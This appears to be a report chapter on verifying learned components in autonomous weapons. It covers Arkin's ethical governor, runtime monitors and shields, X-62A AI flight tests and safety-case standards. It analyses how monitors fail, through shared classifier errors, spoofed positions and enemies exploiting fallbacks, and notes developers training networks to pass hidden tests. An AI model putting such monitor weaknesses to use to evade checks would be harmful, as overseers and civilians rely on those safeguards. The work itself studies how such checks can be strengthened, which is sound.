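Learned behaviour is much harder to verify than rules written in advance. Dennis and Fisher expect it to raise the usual problems of machine learning, whose results are probabilistic and depend on strong assumptions. Formal proof may not be possible, which would leave only testing. Charisi and colleagues think this probably makes learned methods unsuitable for critical systems, whether the methods make the ethical decision or only a lower-level one. That conclusion is too broad, because verifiers can now prove useful properties of small control networks, but it is reasonable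 for a large network that decides whom to attack.

Learning can also produce rules that people can read. In GenEth, ethicists say which of two actions is better in a set of example cases. The program scores each action on features such as harm, benefit and respect for a person's choices, then searches for a logical formula that reproduces the ethicists' preferences. The method is bottom-up because the formula comes from examples, but people can read the formula if it is not too long. Dennis and Fisher say that existing proof techniques can be used on explicit learned rules. A learned formula may still generalise badly from its examples, but the developers can inspect it and correct it by hand before they freeze it.

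### Proved rules and false perceptions

Verifying an agent's rules does not ensure that the information it applies them to is correct. Charisi and colleagues describe an agent that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and chooses the least unethical action. Other components determine which principles each action would break. If they wrongly determine that an attack will harm nobody, the agent can follow its rules exactly and still kill someone.

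The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let c(x) be the label that a trained classifier gives to a scene x, and let r be the written rule that turns a label into an action. A verifier can prove that

r(ambulance) ≠ attack.

The commander, however, needs to know that

r(c(x)) ≠ attack for every scene x that shows an ambulance.

The proof establishes this only if the classifier never labels an ambulance as something the weapon may attack. Suppose a munition may attack only vehicles that its classifier labels as armoured, and it flies over 1,000 ambulances. The classifier labels 970 of them as ambulances, 20 as ordinary trucks and 10 as armoured vehicles. The munition follows its rule in all 1,000 cases and still attacks 10 ambulances.

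A more cautious rule can help, such as one that requires two different sensors to agree or forbids any attack within 200 metres of a known hospital. A verifier can prove that the weapon always applies such a rule. But both sensors may misidentify the same ambulance, the map may be out of date, and jamming may distort the weapon's estimate of its own position.

The proof is still useful because it narrows the search for errors. If the decision program is correct, a wrongful attack must come from false information, a badly chosen rule or a fault in the hardware. Testers can then concentrate on the classifier and count how often it labels an ambulance as something the weapon may attack. A single network that turns images into firing commands produces no intermediate label for testers to examine.

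### What researchers have built

Most systems that researchers have built or designed to behave ethically rely on written rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers that described such systems in enough detail to implement. They classified about 30 as top-down, seven or eight as bottom-up and about a dozen as hybrid. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 works and found none that used ethical principles in a purely bottom-up way.

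These counts show what specialists in machine ethics have tried, which may differ from what works. Both surveys looked for explicit ethical content, so they were likely to find more rule-based systems than learning ones. They also predate the spread of chatbots that learn acceptable behaviour partly from people's ratings. More than half of the papers in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Only two of the papers in that survey dealt specifically with military uses.

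The number of hybrids also depends on the definition. Charisi and colleagues knew of no working hybrid in 2017, although several that Tolmeijer and colleagues list predate that year. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checks a weapon's proposed attacks against written rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as a hybrid, while Charisi and colleagues give it as an example of rule-based design.

### The best case for rules and for learning

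Rules are easiest to defend for a narrow task. Charisi and colleagues recommend them for limited settings where designers can predict the situations that will arise, because people can then choose the principles carefully and verify the system before use. A weapon that attacks only warships in a stretch of open sea needs far fewer rules than a robot that patrols a town. Gaps in the rules may also do less damage in a weapon than in other machines. The smart home harmed people by failing to act, while a weapon that has no rule for a situation can usually hold its fire. However, if a ship's defences hold fire against an incoming missile because the rules do not cover its flight path, the crew may die.

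Chaput and colleagues defend learning on the grounds that rules cannot adapt to unknown situations or to changes in what society considers right. The argument about society is weaker for weapons than for household robots, because the laws of war change slowly and a military can retrain its systems between missions. The argument about unknown situations is stronger. A rule against attacking people who surrender is short, but people may surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt or climbing out of a vehicle without their rifles. A system trained on many examples is more likely to recognise these different signs of surrender than one given a list of gestures.

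But this is mainly an argument for learned perception. To justify having a system learn when to attack, developers would have to show that it harms fewer civilians than written rules using the same classifier, in situations that were new to the developers of both designs. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for checking whether an ethical machine works as it should, and little agreement on what the correct answers would be.

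## Hybrid designs: rule-based checks on learned components

Designers can combine rules with learning by having a learned component propose each action and a simpler component check it. The checker allows, changes or blocks the action. Engineers can verify the checker even though they cannot fully verify the learned component. For example, if a trained autopilot commands a turn that would take a drone outside its permitted area, the checker can tighten the turn or make the drone circle where it is.

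The checker uses no information about how the autopilot chose the turn, so engineers can retrain the autopilot without verifying the checker again. This removes much of the trouble that regressions cause. But a checker can only enforce limits on things it can measure. Checkers on movement already save pilots' lives. The best-known checker on the decision to fire, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, ran as a prototype in a simulator.

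### The ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to *Communications of the ACM*. He set out the design in a 2007 report and then built the prototype with his students. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* reproduces the report's abstract, which recommends building ethical limits into a robot's behaviour from the start and suppressing any unethical action it still proposes. The governor, which does the suppressing, is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe limits.

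The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It handles each proposal in five steps:

1. The perception system gives each object a label, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty.
2. The governor turns this and other information, such as maps, into statements that are either true or false. One is "target identified", which requires the certainty to exceed a threshold set before the mission. Others are "target inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) and "target near a cultural landmark".
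3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks the obligations, which are orders to attack particular kinds of target, such as enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

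If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, the condition in steps 3 and 4 is

(no Fᵢ is true) and (at least one Oⱼ is true).

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) require an order to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition, so a weapon with an empty list of obligations can never fire. Their reason is that an order makes it easier to establish who is responsible, because somebody wrote it and an operator accepted it before the mission.

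For the fifth step, the prototype rates the military necessity of attacking each target from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. Arkin and his students invented these limits for the demonstration, along with figures for each weapon:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians |
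|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon could neutralize the target. It discards the points that would break a prohibition and picks the remaining one with the least expected harm. If that harm is above the limit, the software moves on to a less effective weapon. This procedure doesn't necessarily find the least harmful attack, because it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. If a bomb's best release point is just within the limit, the software never checks whether a less effective missile would have harmed no one nearby.

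Somebody still has to choose the limits, but commanders and lawyers can at least read them and object.

### Overriding the governor

An operator can override the governor in either direction. One person can stop an attack immediately. Permitting an attack the governor has blocked requires coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

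In their design, an override reverses the governor's answer. This creates a hazard that a model checker could find. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted attack on a convoy, and a moment later the convoy drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, it now turns "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person requirement prevents this only if the software treats stopping and permitting as separate commands. A safer rule would be

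fire = (governor permits or two people authorize) and nobody has ordered a stop.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his students tested the governor on a simulated drone. They had the drone's other software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to block.

One scenario recreated a 2006 incident in which the US military decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cultural property, including the cemetery.

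In another scenario, the mission included an order to attack convoys, and an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one that spared both but could kill the people in the taxi. The rules permitted this because the convoy's rating allowed limited collateral damage.

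These scenarios show that a program can apply such rules to a clear set of facts. The simulation supplied correct labels for the fighters and vehicles, so it did not test whether a weapon could establish those facts itself. Arkin and his students described accurate identification as a major assumption of their research.

### Objections to the governor and Arkin's replies

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists reliably telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining" for robots, but expects better sensors to help. He also argues that robots should be compared with real soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for more information where a frightened soldier might shoot. It also feels no anger. In a 2006 survey that he cites, about 10% of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging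 their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels.

The survey is good evidence that anger endangers civilians, but it cannot show how often a robot without anger would attack a farmer after misclassifying his pipe as a rifle.

Other critics focus on responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that somebody must be answerable for a war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous robot did. Andreas Matthias argues that operators cannot predict how a machine that learns will behave, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.

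Arkin and colleagues reply with a second program, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, it checks the operator's training record and displays each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the obligations one by one, then type their name. To answer Matthias, the researchers also advise against opaque machine learning in the parts of the system that apply the ethical rules. Those rules may change only between missions, and only in ways that people can inspect.

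This is a reasonable answer for the rules, but it doesn't account for a trained classifier that supplies the facts to which the rules are applied. An operator can understand every obligation and still be unable to predict which vehicles the classifier will mislabel. The typed name records who authorized the mission, but it doesn't give that person more control over it.

The researchers' test of the advisor was also very limited. An experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right rules in both. The researchers did not yet know whether it would change real operators' decisions. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when or whether the Pentagon would use Arkin's system.

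### Runtime assurance

Aerospace engineers use a similar structure, called runtime assurance, to control movement. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

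*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how a design called the Simplex architecture can protect an aircraft from the mistakes of a pilot or a neural network. The pilot or network is the primary controller, which nobody has fully verified. A monitor watches the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed. When the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller.

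The monitor must intervene before the aircraft reaches the limit. A car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that does not break the rule at that moment. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the system from ever breaking the rule.

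For a simple case, consider a drone with rotors flying at 20 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area. The backup controller can brake at 5 m/s², but half a second passes before braking begins. The drone then needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres before the boundary. At twice the speed, the distance is 180 metres. If the drone's position could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor must add 10 metres to these figures. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a drone that starts to respond at 50 metres will stop 10 metres outside its area.

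A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller might make it circle instead. At 20 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the circle has a radius of 20² / 5 = 80 metres. The same half-second delay adds 10 metres, so the monitor must act 90 metres out.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. Let u_des be the command from the primary controller, u_b the command from the backup and u_act the command that reaches the motors. Then

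u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise.

A drone that starts in the safe set will stay in it. The rule passes on the primary controller's command only when the next state will also be in the safe set. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by the definition of the safe set, the backup can keep the drone inside it. The next state is therefore safe in both cases, and the same argument applies to every later state. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the controller could be a network far too large to verify.

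The proof depends on accurate state measurements and predictions. If the drone is heavier than modeled, or an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, it may cross the boundary even though the software has followed the rule. Engineers can add a buffer to allow for a known range of errors, and they can have the system check its own sensors. Auto GCAS, for example, does not act when a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

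The standards organization ASTM International has turned the approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a near-term route to certifying aircraft whose main controllers cannot meet traditional standards. The standard covers designs with several backup controllers, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These goals can conflict, and one experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, so it might leave its permitted area to avoid a hillside. Designers of an armed drone that flies near a border would have to decide in advance whether leaving the permitted area is worse than crashing.

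### Smaller corrections and shielded learning

A switch to full braking is abrupt, and the system may flick back and forth between controllers near the limit. Engineers can instead use a filter that makes the smallest change needed to keep the aircraft safe. The filter chooses the command u that minimizes

(u − u_des)²

subject to a safety condition. The condition often comes from a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

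For the rotor drone, we can ignore the delay and let h be the distance to the boundary minus the braking distance. If d is the distance, v the speed and u the acceleration (negative for braking), then h = d − v²/10, and h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/5). The filter could allow h to shrink by no more than half its current value per second, so that it shrinks ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

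−v(1 + u/5) ≥ −0.5h.

At 20 m/s, this simplifies to u ≤ 5(h/40 − 1), which gives the following limits:

| Distance to boundary | h | What the filter requires at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 | Accelerate at no more than 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | Do not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The drone starts slowing well before it needs full braking. If the autopilot is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

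The Robotarium, a laboratory where people can control small robots over the internet, uses filters of this kind. Its staff cannot verify all the code that strangers upload, so they treat it as a black box and let the filter prevent collisions. A military could treat a trained autopilot much the same way.

Developers can also use a checker, called a shield in this case, while a program learns by trial and error. The program has to try new actions, some of which could destroy a real aircraft. Deducting points for dangerous actions only makes them less likely, whereas a shield blocks them regardless of the score. A shield could have kept Heron's program from making head-on gun attacks if the designers had remembered to include the US Air Force's training rule against them. A shield can check that rule because it concerns the positions and directions of two aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say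 that researchers have not settled how best to use shields in training.

### False alarms

A monitor can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. The engineers behind Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This ranking makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions when it is switched off, and one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably cause pilots to switch it off.

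To find out when pilots would accept an intervention, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the engineers decided that the system should wait until the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash. A monitor on a learned autopilot needs the same kind of tuning. If it takes over too early, the drone may not complete its mission, but if it waits too long, the backup controller may be unable to help.

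Hobbs and colleagues warn against adding runtime assurance where a simple controller would do, because the extra parts can fail, need testing and give hackers more to attack. Even where a monitor is appropriate, they think designers still need some confidence in the primary controller, since an autopilot that constantly triggers its backup will be safe but useless.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

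DARPA combined several of these safeguards when it tested learned piloting programs in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that programs from four developers flew the aircraft over several days in December 2022. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take control. DARPA had no major problems but found some differences from simulation.

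According to DefenseScoop (2024), the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September, it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose encounters. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory announced who won, according to The Washington Times (2024).

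Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But an aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who waited until a collision looked likely would have had almost no time to prevent it. This is a good reason to have an automatic monitor as well.

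The 21 flights are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all of them had been dogfights with identical software, a record of no interventions would show with 95% confidence only that the safety pilot would have to intervene on fewer than about 13% of flights. But the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. The tests show that learned pilots can fly a fighter in close combat under supervision, but not how often they would fail without supervision.

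In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. In tests that April, an agent used targeting information from a real sensor to intercept a live target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The aircraft tracked the target, a T-38 jet, with an infrared sensor, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

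Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel set of flights that tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. These rules appear to act as a runtime monitor.

The intercepts required more perception than the 2020 simulator contest, where programs received exact positions. But the testers chose the target, a T-38, and the agent had to fly into position against it. The agent did not have to determine whether the T-38 was an enemy, and a monitor that checked the agent's flight path could not have determined this.

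### Why a target is harder to check than a boundary

A boundary monitor is useful because its information doesn't come from the trained autopilot. Satellite navigation can measure the drone's position, and an airspeed sensor can measure its speed through the air. A mistake by the autopilot doesn't make either measurement less accurate.

No instrument measures whether a person is a lawful target, so a checker on the decision to fire often has to rely on the same camera as the classifier, or on a second network trained on similar pictures. In Arkin's governor, the rule against firing outside the kill zone depends mainly on position, so a verified checker with good navigation could enforce it well. The governor also treats wounded or surrendering fighters as noncombatants, but it can protect them only if the perception system recognizes them as such.

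To see how much this matters, suppose that a munition will attack a vehicle only if both its classifier and a separate checker label it as a lawful target. Each wrongly does so for 1 ambulance in 100. The chance that both are wrong about the same ambulance is

P(classifier wrong) × P(checker wrong, given that the classifier is wrong).

If the classifier's and checker's errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if snow on the roof causes both errors, the checker may be wrong every time the classifier is. The chance is then 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 100, and the checker has prevented no attacks on ambulances.

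| Share of the classifier's errors that the checker repeats | Attacks per 10,000 ambulances |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 100% (same scenes) | 100 |

Each component is correct on 99% of ambulances in every row, so testing them separately cannot show which row applies. Testers need to run the checker on ambulances that the classifier got wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the checker repeats fewer than 10% of the classifier's errors, they need to test it on 29 of these ambulances and see no repeated errors. The classifier gets one ambulance in 100 wrong, so finding 29 errors takes about 2,900 ambulances. Showing that the checker repeats fewer than 1% of the errors would take about 30,000 ambulances.

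A list of hospital coordinates is a stronger check than a second network that looks at the same image, because snow can degrade the image but does not affect the list, though the list will not help with an ambulance on the road.

Monitors that enforce the operating domain can have the same weakness. A munition approved only for clear daylight could measure brightness with a simple light sensor, but it might need a trained network to recognize fog. The National Academies warn that such a network will also make errors. If thin fog confuses both the classifier and the fog detector, the munition may continue its attack in conditions the rule was meant to exclude.

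### When holding fire is not safe

A cautious checker is much easier to design for a weapon than for an aircraft, because a weapon's backup can often be to hold fire, while an aircraft's backup has to keep it flying when the main controller fails.

One of the two kinds of error is often much more serious than the other. Ellis and colleagues note that a driverless car usually does much less harm by stopping unnecessarily than by hitting a pedestrian. Similarly, a munition that spares a tank may get another chance to attack it, but an attack on an ambulance cannot be undone. A munition can also try to reduce its uncertainty before abandoning an attack. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object, and a munition could circle to view the object from another angle.

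But holding fire is a safe option only while the munition can still abort its attack. A munition diving at 50 m/s covers the last 100 metres in two seconds. If its classifier first detects a stretcher beside the target tank during those two seconds, it may be too late to pull up. Disarming the warhead would prevent the explosion, but the munition would still hit something and might leave explosives behind. The checker therefore needs a safe set for the attack as well as for the flight path. It has to confirm the target before the munition passes the last point at which it can pull out of the dive, and it should keep checking until then.

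Holding fire can also lead directly to deaths, as when a ship is under missile attack or soldiers depend on an armed drone to protect them. Firing by default is no safer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin cites this as an example of people under stress fitting new information to what they already believe, and argues that robots need not do so. A robot would still have to tell the airliner from an attacker. Since neither default is safe in such a case, the designers have to decide how certain the system must be before it fires, and its estimate of that certainty may come from the same learned component the checker was supposed to guard against.

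An enemy who knows the fallback can exploit it. If a munition holds fire near hospitals, the enemy can park its guns beside one. If the munition also holds fire when it loses satellite navigation, a jammer may be enough to protect the guns. This does not make the rules wrong, but a force whose munitions keep missing chances to attack may lower the certainty threshold or switch the checker off, as F-16 pilots might have done after one false pull-up. Testers therefore need to measure how often a checker blocks lawful attacks and how often it lets unlawful ones through.

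## Proposals for certifying learned components before deployment

Proofs, trials and runtime monitors each cover part of a weapon, so somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence is sufficient before an army deploys it. Most current proposals ask developers to set out that judgement in an assurance case. The most detailed proposals come from driverless cars and civil aviation, but a military certifier could use much of what they require.

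### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this classifier is safe enough for this mission". Engineers break the claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, proof or record to support it. They then write an argument for why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the main one. The case also includes the conditions under which the claim holds and the assumptions behind it. A careful team adds what some engineers call defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate.

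*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same main claim for every US military AI system. The claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. When the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document that supports it a safety case.

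Suppose an army wants to send loitering munitions against armoured vehicles in a desert valley after evacuating its civilians. The operating domain is daylight, clear weather and heights of 100 to 300 metres inside the valley. The main claim is that a munition used in this domain will attack a civilian vehicle on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000. A short case for it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
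|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble what the munition will see | Records of the place, time and camera for each image | Local vehicles may carry loads that the images do not show |
| The classifier labels fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as armoured | No such errors on 299 independent civilian vehicles | The vehicles all came from one region |
| The munition runs the network that the team tested | The same tests, repeated on the munition's own computer | A software update could change the results |
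| The munition stays inside the valley | A proof of the boundary monitor, and flight tests | Jamming could distort its position |
| **Weakest link:** the valley contains no civilian vehicles | Evacuation records and two days of drone surveillance | People may have hidden or come back |

To see why the last claim is the weakest, suppose that 20 civilian vehicles remain whenever the army wrongly declares the valley clear. If the classifier mislabels 1% of them independently, the chance that it labels at least one as armoured is

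1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

To keep wrongful attacks below 1 mission in 1,000, the army must wrongly declare the valley clear on fewer than about 1 mission in 180. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 540 evacuations, each followed by a thorough ground search that found no civilian vehicles. An army is very unlikely to have such a record. Even with one, the figures for the classifier and the evacuations could each be wrong up to 5% of the time, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence.

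The team could rely less on the evacuation by testing the classifier more. If the classifier made no errors on 2,995 civilian vehicles, its error rate would be below 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a mistake among 20 vehicles would fall to about 2%. It would then be acceptable for the army to be wrong about the valley on up to 1 mission in 20, and about 60 evacuations could show that it met this limit. The written case shows this trade-off, but the classifier's accuracy alone would not have shown how much depended on the evacuation.

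### What the main proposals require

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, describes how to build such a case for a single trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. The current account is by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, who work through the example of a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. The method has six stages:

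1. **Scope.** The team states what the component must do, without mentioning machine learning. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into something it can measure on a network. Here, the detector must reach an average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.
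3. **Data.** The team shows that its images are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between categories and complete enough to cover the stated conditions. It keeps one set of images away from the developers.
4. **Learning.** Developers log each design choice with their reasons, and choose between candidate networks using a separate set of test images.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers run the network on the images the developers have not seen. These include more than the usual share of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Testers can add formal proofs where they are feasible.
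6. **Deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the hardware in the car, because a small computer may have to store the weights less precisely. It also plans how to monitor the network in use.

The second stage needs the most care for a weapon. Average precision combines missed signs and false alarms in one number, so a detector can make up for more false alarms by missing fewer signs. For a munition, false alarms are usually far worse than misses, so a military certifier should set separate limits for the two errors. The third stage can require a lot of data collection, because the listed conditions for the stop-sign detector allow up to 1,728 combinations and the team needs images of every combination that can occur.

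Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still lack precise ways to choose safety measures for a network and to show that its data is good enough. AMLAS mainly covers components trained on labelled examples, and engineers have to combine it with a safety case for the rest of the system.

A team can follow AMLAS whether a component's failure would be a nuisance or would kill people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Developers must also show that the network performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

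EASA grades airborne software by how serious a failure would be, from level A for the most serious down to level D and below. For now, it will accept components trained on labelled data only at level C or lower, because it has little experience with them and no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives. For components trained on unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA has no authority over weapons, but an equally cautious military certifier would probably reject a trained classifier wherever its mistakes alone could kill civilians.

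Issue 02 also covers only systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. An autonomous weapon would belong to EASA's next category, advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Proposed Issue 03 adds this category, along with reinforcement learning and rule-based AI (EASA, 2026). The agency took comments on it until August 2026, but its formal rule-making is further behind. Its November 2025 proposal covers only training on labelled and unlabelled data, with reinforcement learning and hybrid systems to follow (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

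UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, requires a safety case for the whole product. The current third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists topics the case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and changes over the product's life, but developers choose how to address them. For example, they might argue that the vehicle steers around any pedestrian it detects and stops if it cannot.

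UL explains that its standard does not define performance criteria for safety, and the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company audits itself, and an independent assessor then reviews the case. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a Mobility Engineering article on the first edition, reports that the assessor may be one of the company's own employees, though the engineer Philip Koopman recommends an outside firm. The company receives no special certificate and need not announce that it complies. These arrangements would be too weak for a weapon, because its safety case is likely to be secret and its potential victims cannot choose another supplier.

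In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic argue that a state has a moral duty to test an AI-enabled weapon rigorously before deploying it, because a premature release could start a war by mistake or kill civilians during one. They argue that testing should continue throughout the weapon's life. They draw on a US military plan for testing the algorithm, the way people work with it, the assembled system and finally its use by real troops in realistic scenarios. When a component or its environment changes, testers must decide whether to retest that component or treat the whole system as a new weapon.

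This modular approach saves work when only one part has changed, but it requires test data for each part. Regan and Davidovic note that this data is difficult to assemble because private companies often supply the AI components. They also warn that fear of a rival's progress may lead states to skip tests. They suggest that states publish how they test weapons, without revealing technical details, to reassure one another. This would reassure rivals only mildly, because they could not check whether a state followed its published procedure.

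### Safeguards the proposals share

The proposals overlap a good deal in the safeguards they use. Each safeguard reduces some of the difficulties with learned components and leaves others:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the operating domain | Incomplete specifications and foreseeable distribution shift | The weapon may leave the domain, or an enemy may change conditions inside it |
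| Freezing the weights before fielding | Learning after fielding | The network goes out of date |
| Documenting the training data | Gaps in the examples that replace a specification | Opacity, since the records do not show what the network learned |
| Independent assessors | Mistakes the developers overlooked, including deliberate deception | Conditions that the assessors also fail to foresee |
| Staged release | Unexpected interactions between components | Rare failures, and enemies who adapt later |
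| Monitoring with a trigger for retesting | Distribution shift in service | Harm that occurs before the trigger |

Restricting the domain is probably the most useful of these proposals, because it can remove whole categories of object from the problem. But the certifier then needs evidence that the weapon will be used only in that domain, and this evidence may be weaker than the evidence about the classifier, as in the desert valley example. Paterson and colleagues say researchers are still working out how to show that a description of an operating domain is complete.

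Freezing the weights conflicts with the pace of military updates. AMLAS assumes that training ends before verification, so the tested network is the one in use. The US Department of Defense (2025) warns in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Kapusta and colleagues would allow retraining but treat it as a modification that needs review. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

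Each programme decides what counts as a major change. A certifier could keep a fixed set of difficult test cases and order a full retest if a new version does worse on any important group, such as ambulances in snow. The developers must not see these cases, or they may train the network to pass them. Counting the weights that changed would not be enough, because the size of an adjustment does not determine how many of the network's answers it alters.

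Regan and Davidovic cite a comparison between staged release and the training of medical residents, who take on riskier tasks without supervision as they gain experience. A munition might at first only report what it would attack, then attack with an operator's approval, and later attack alone in a narrow area. The early stages would reveal common problems before the munition attacks alone, but a short trial stage includes too few missions to justify much confidence about rare errors.

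Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its developers discovered this hazard only in deployment and had to revise their analysis.

A hospital can usually compare a diagnosis with later results, but an army often cannot determine what a munition hit. Suppose a munition starts making mistakes on 10% of attacks, and investigators can determine what was hit in only one attack in five. If the first confirmed mistake triggers a retest, the retest will come after an average of 50 attacks, five of them on the wrong object. Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning. For example, the army could suspend the weapon when its cameras start recording much darker images than those in the tests.

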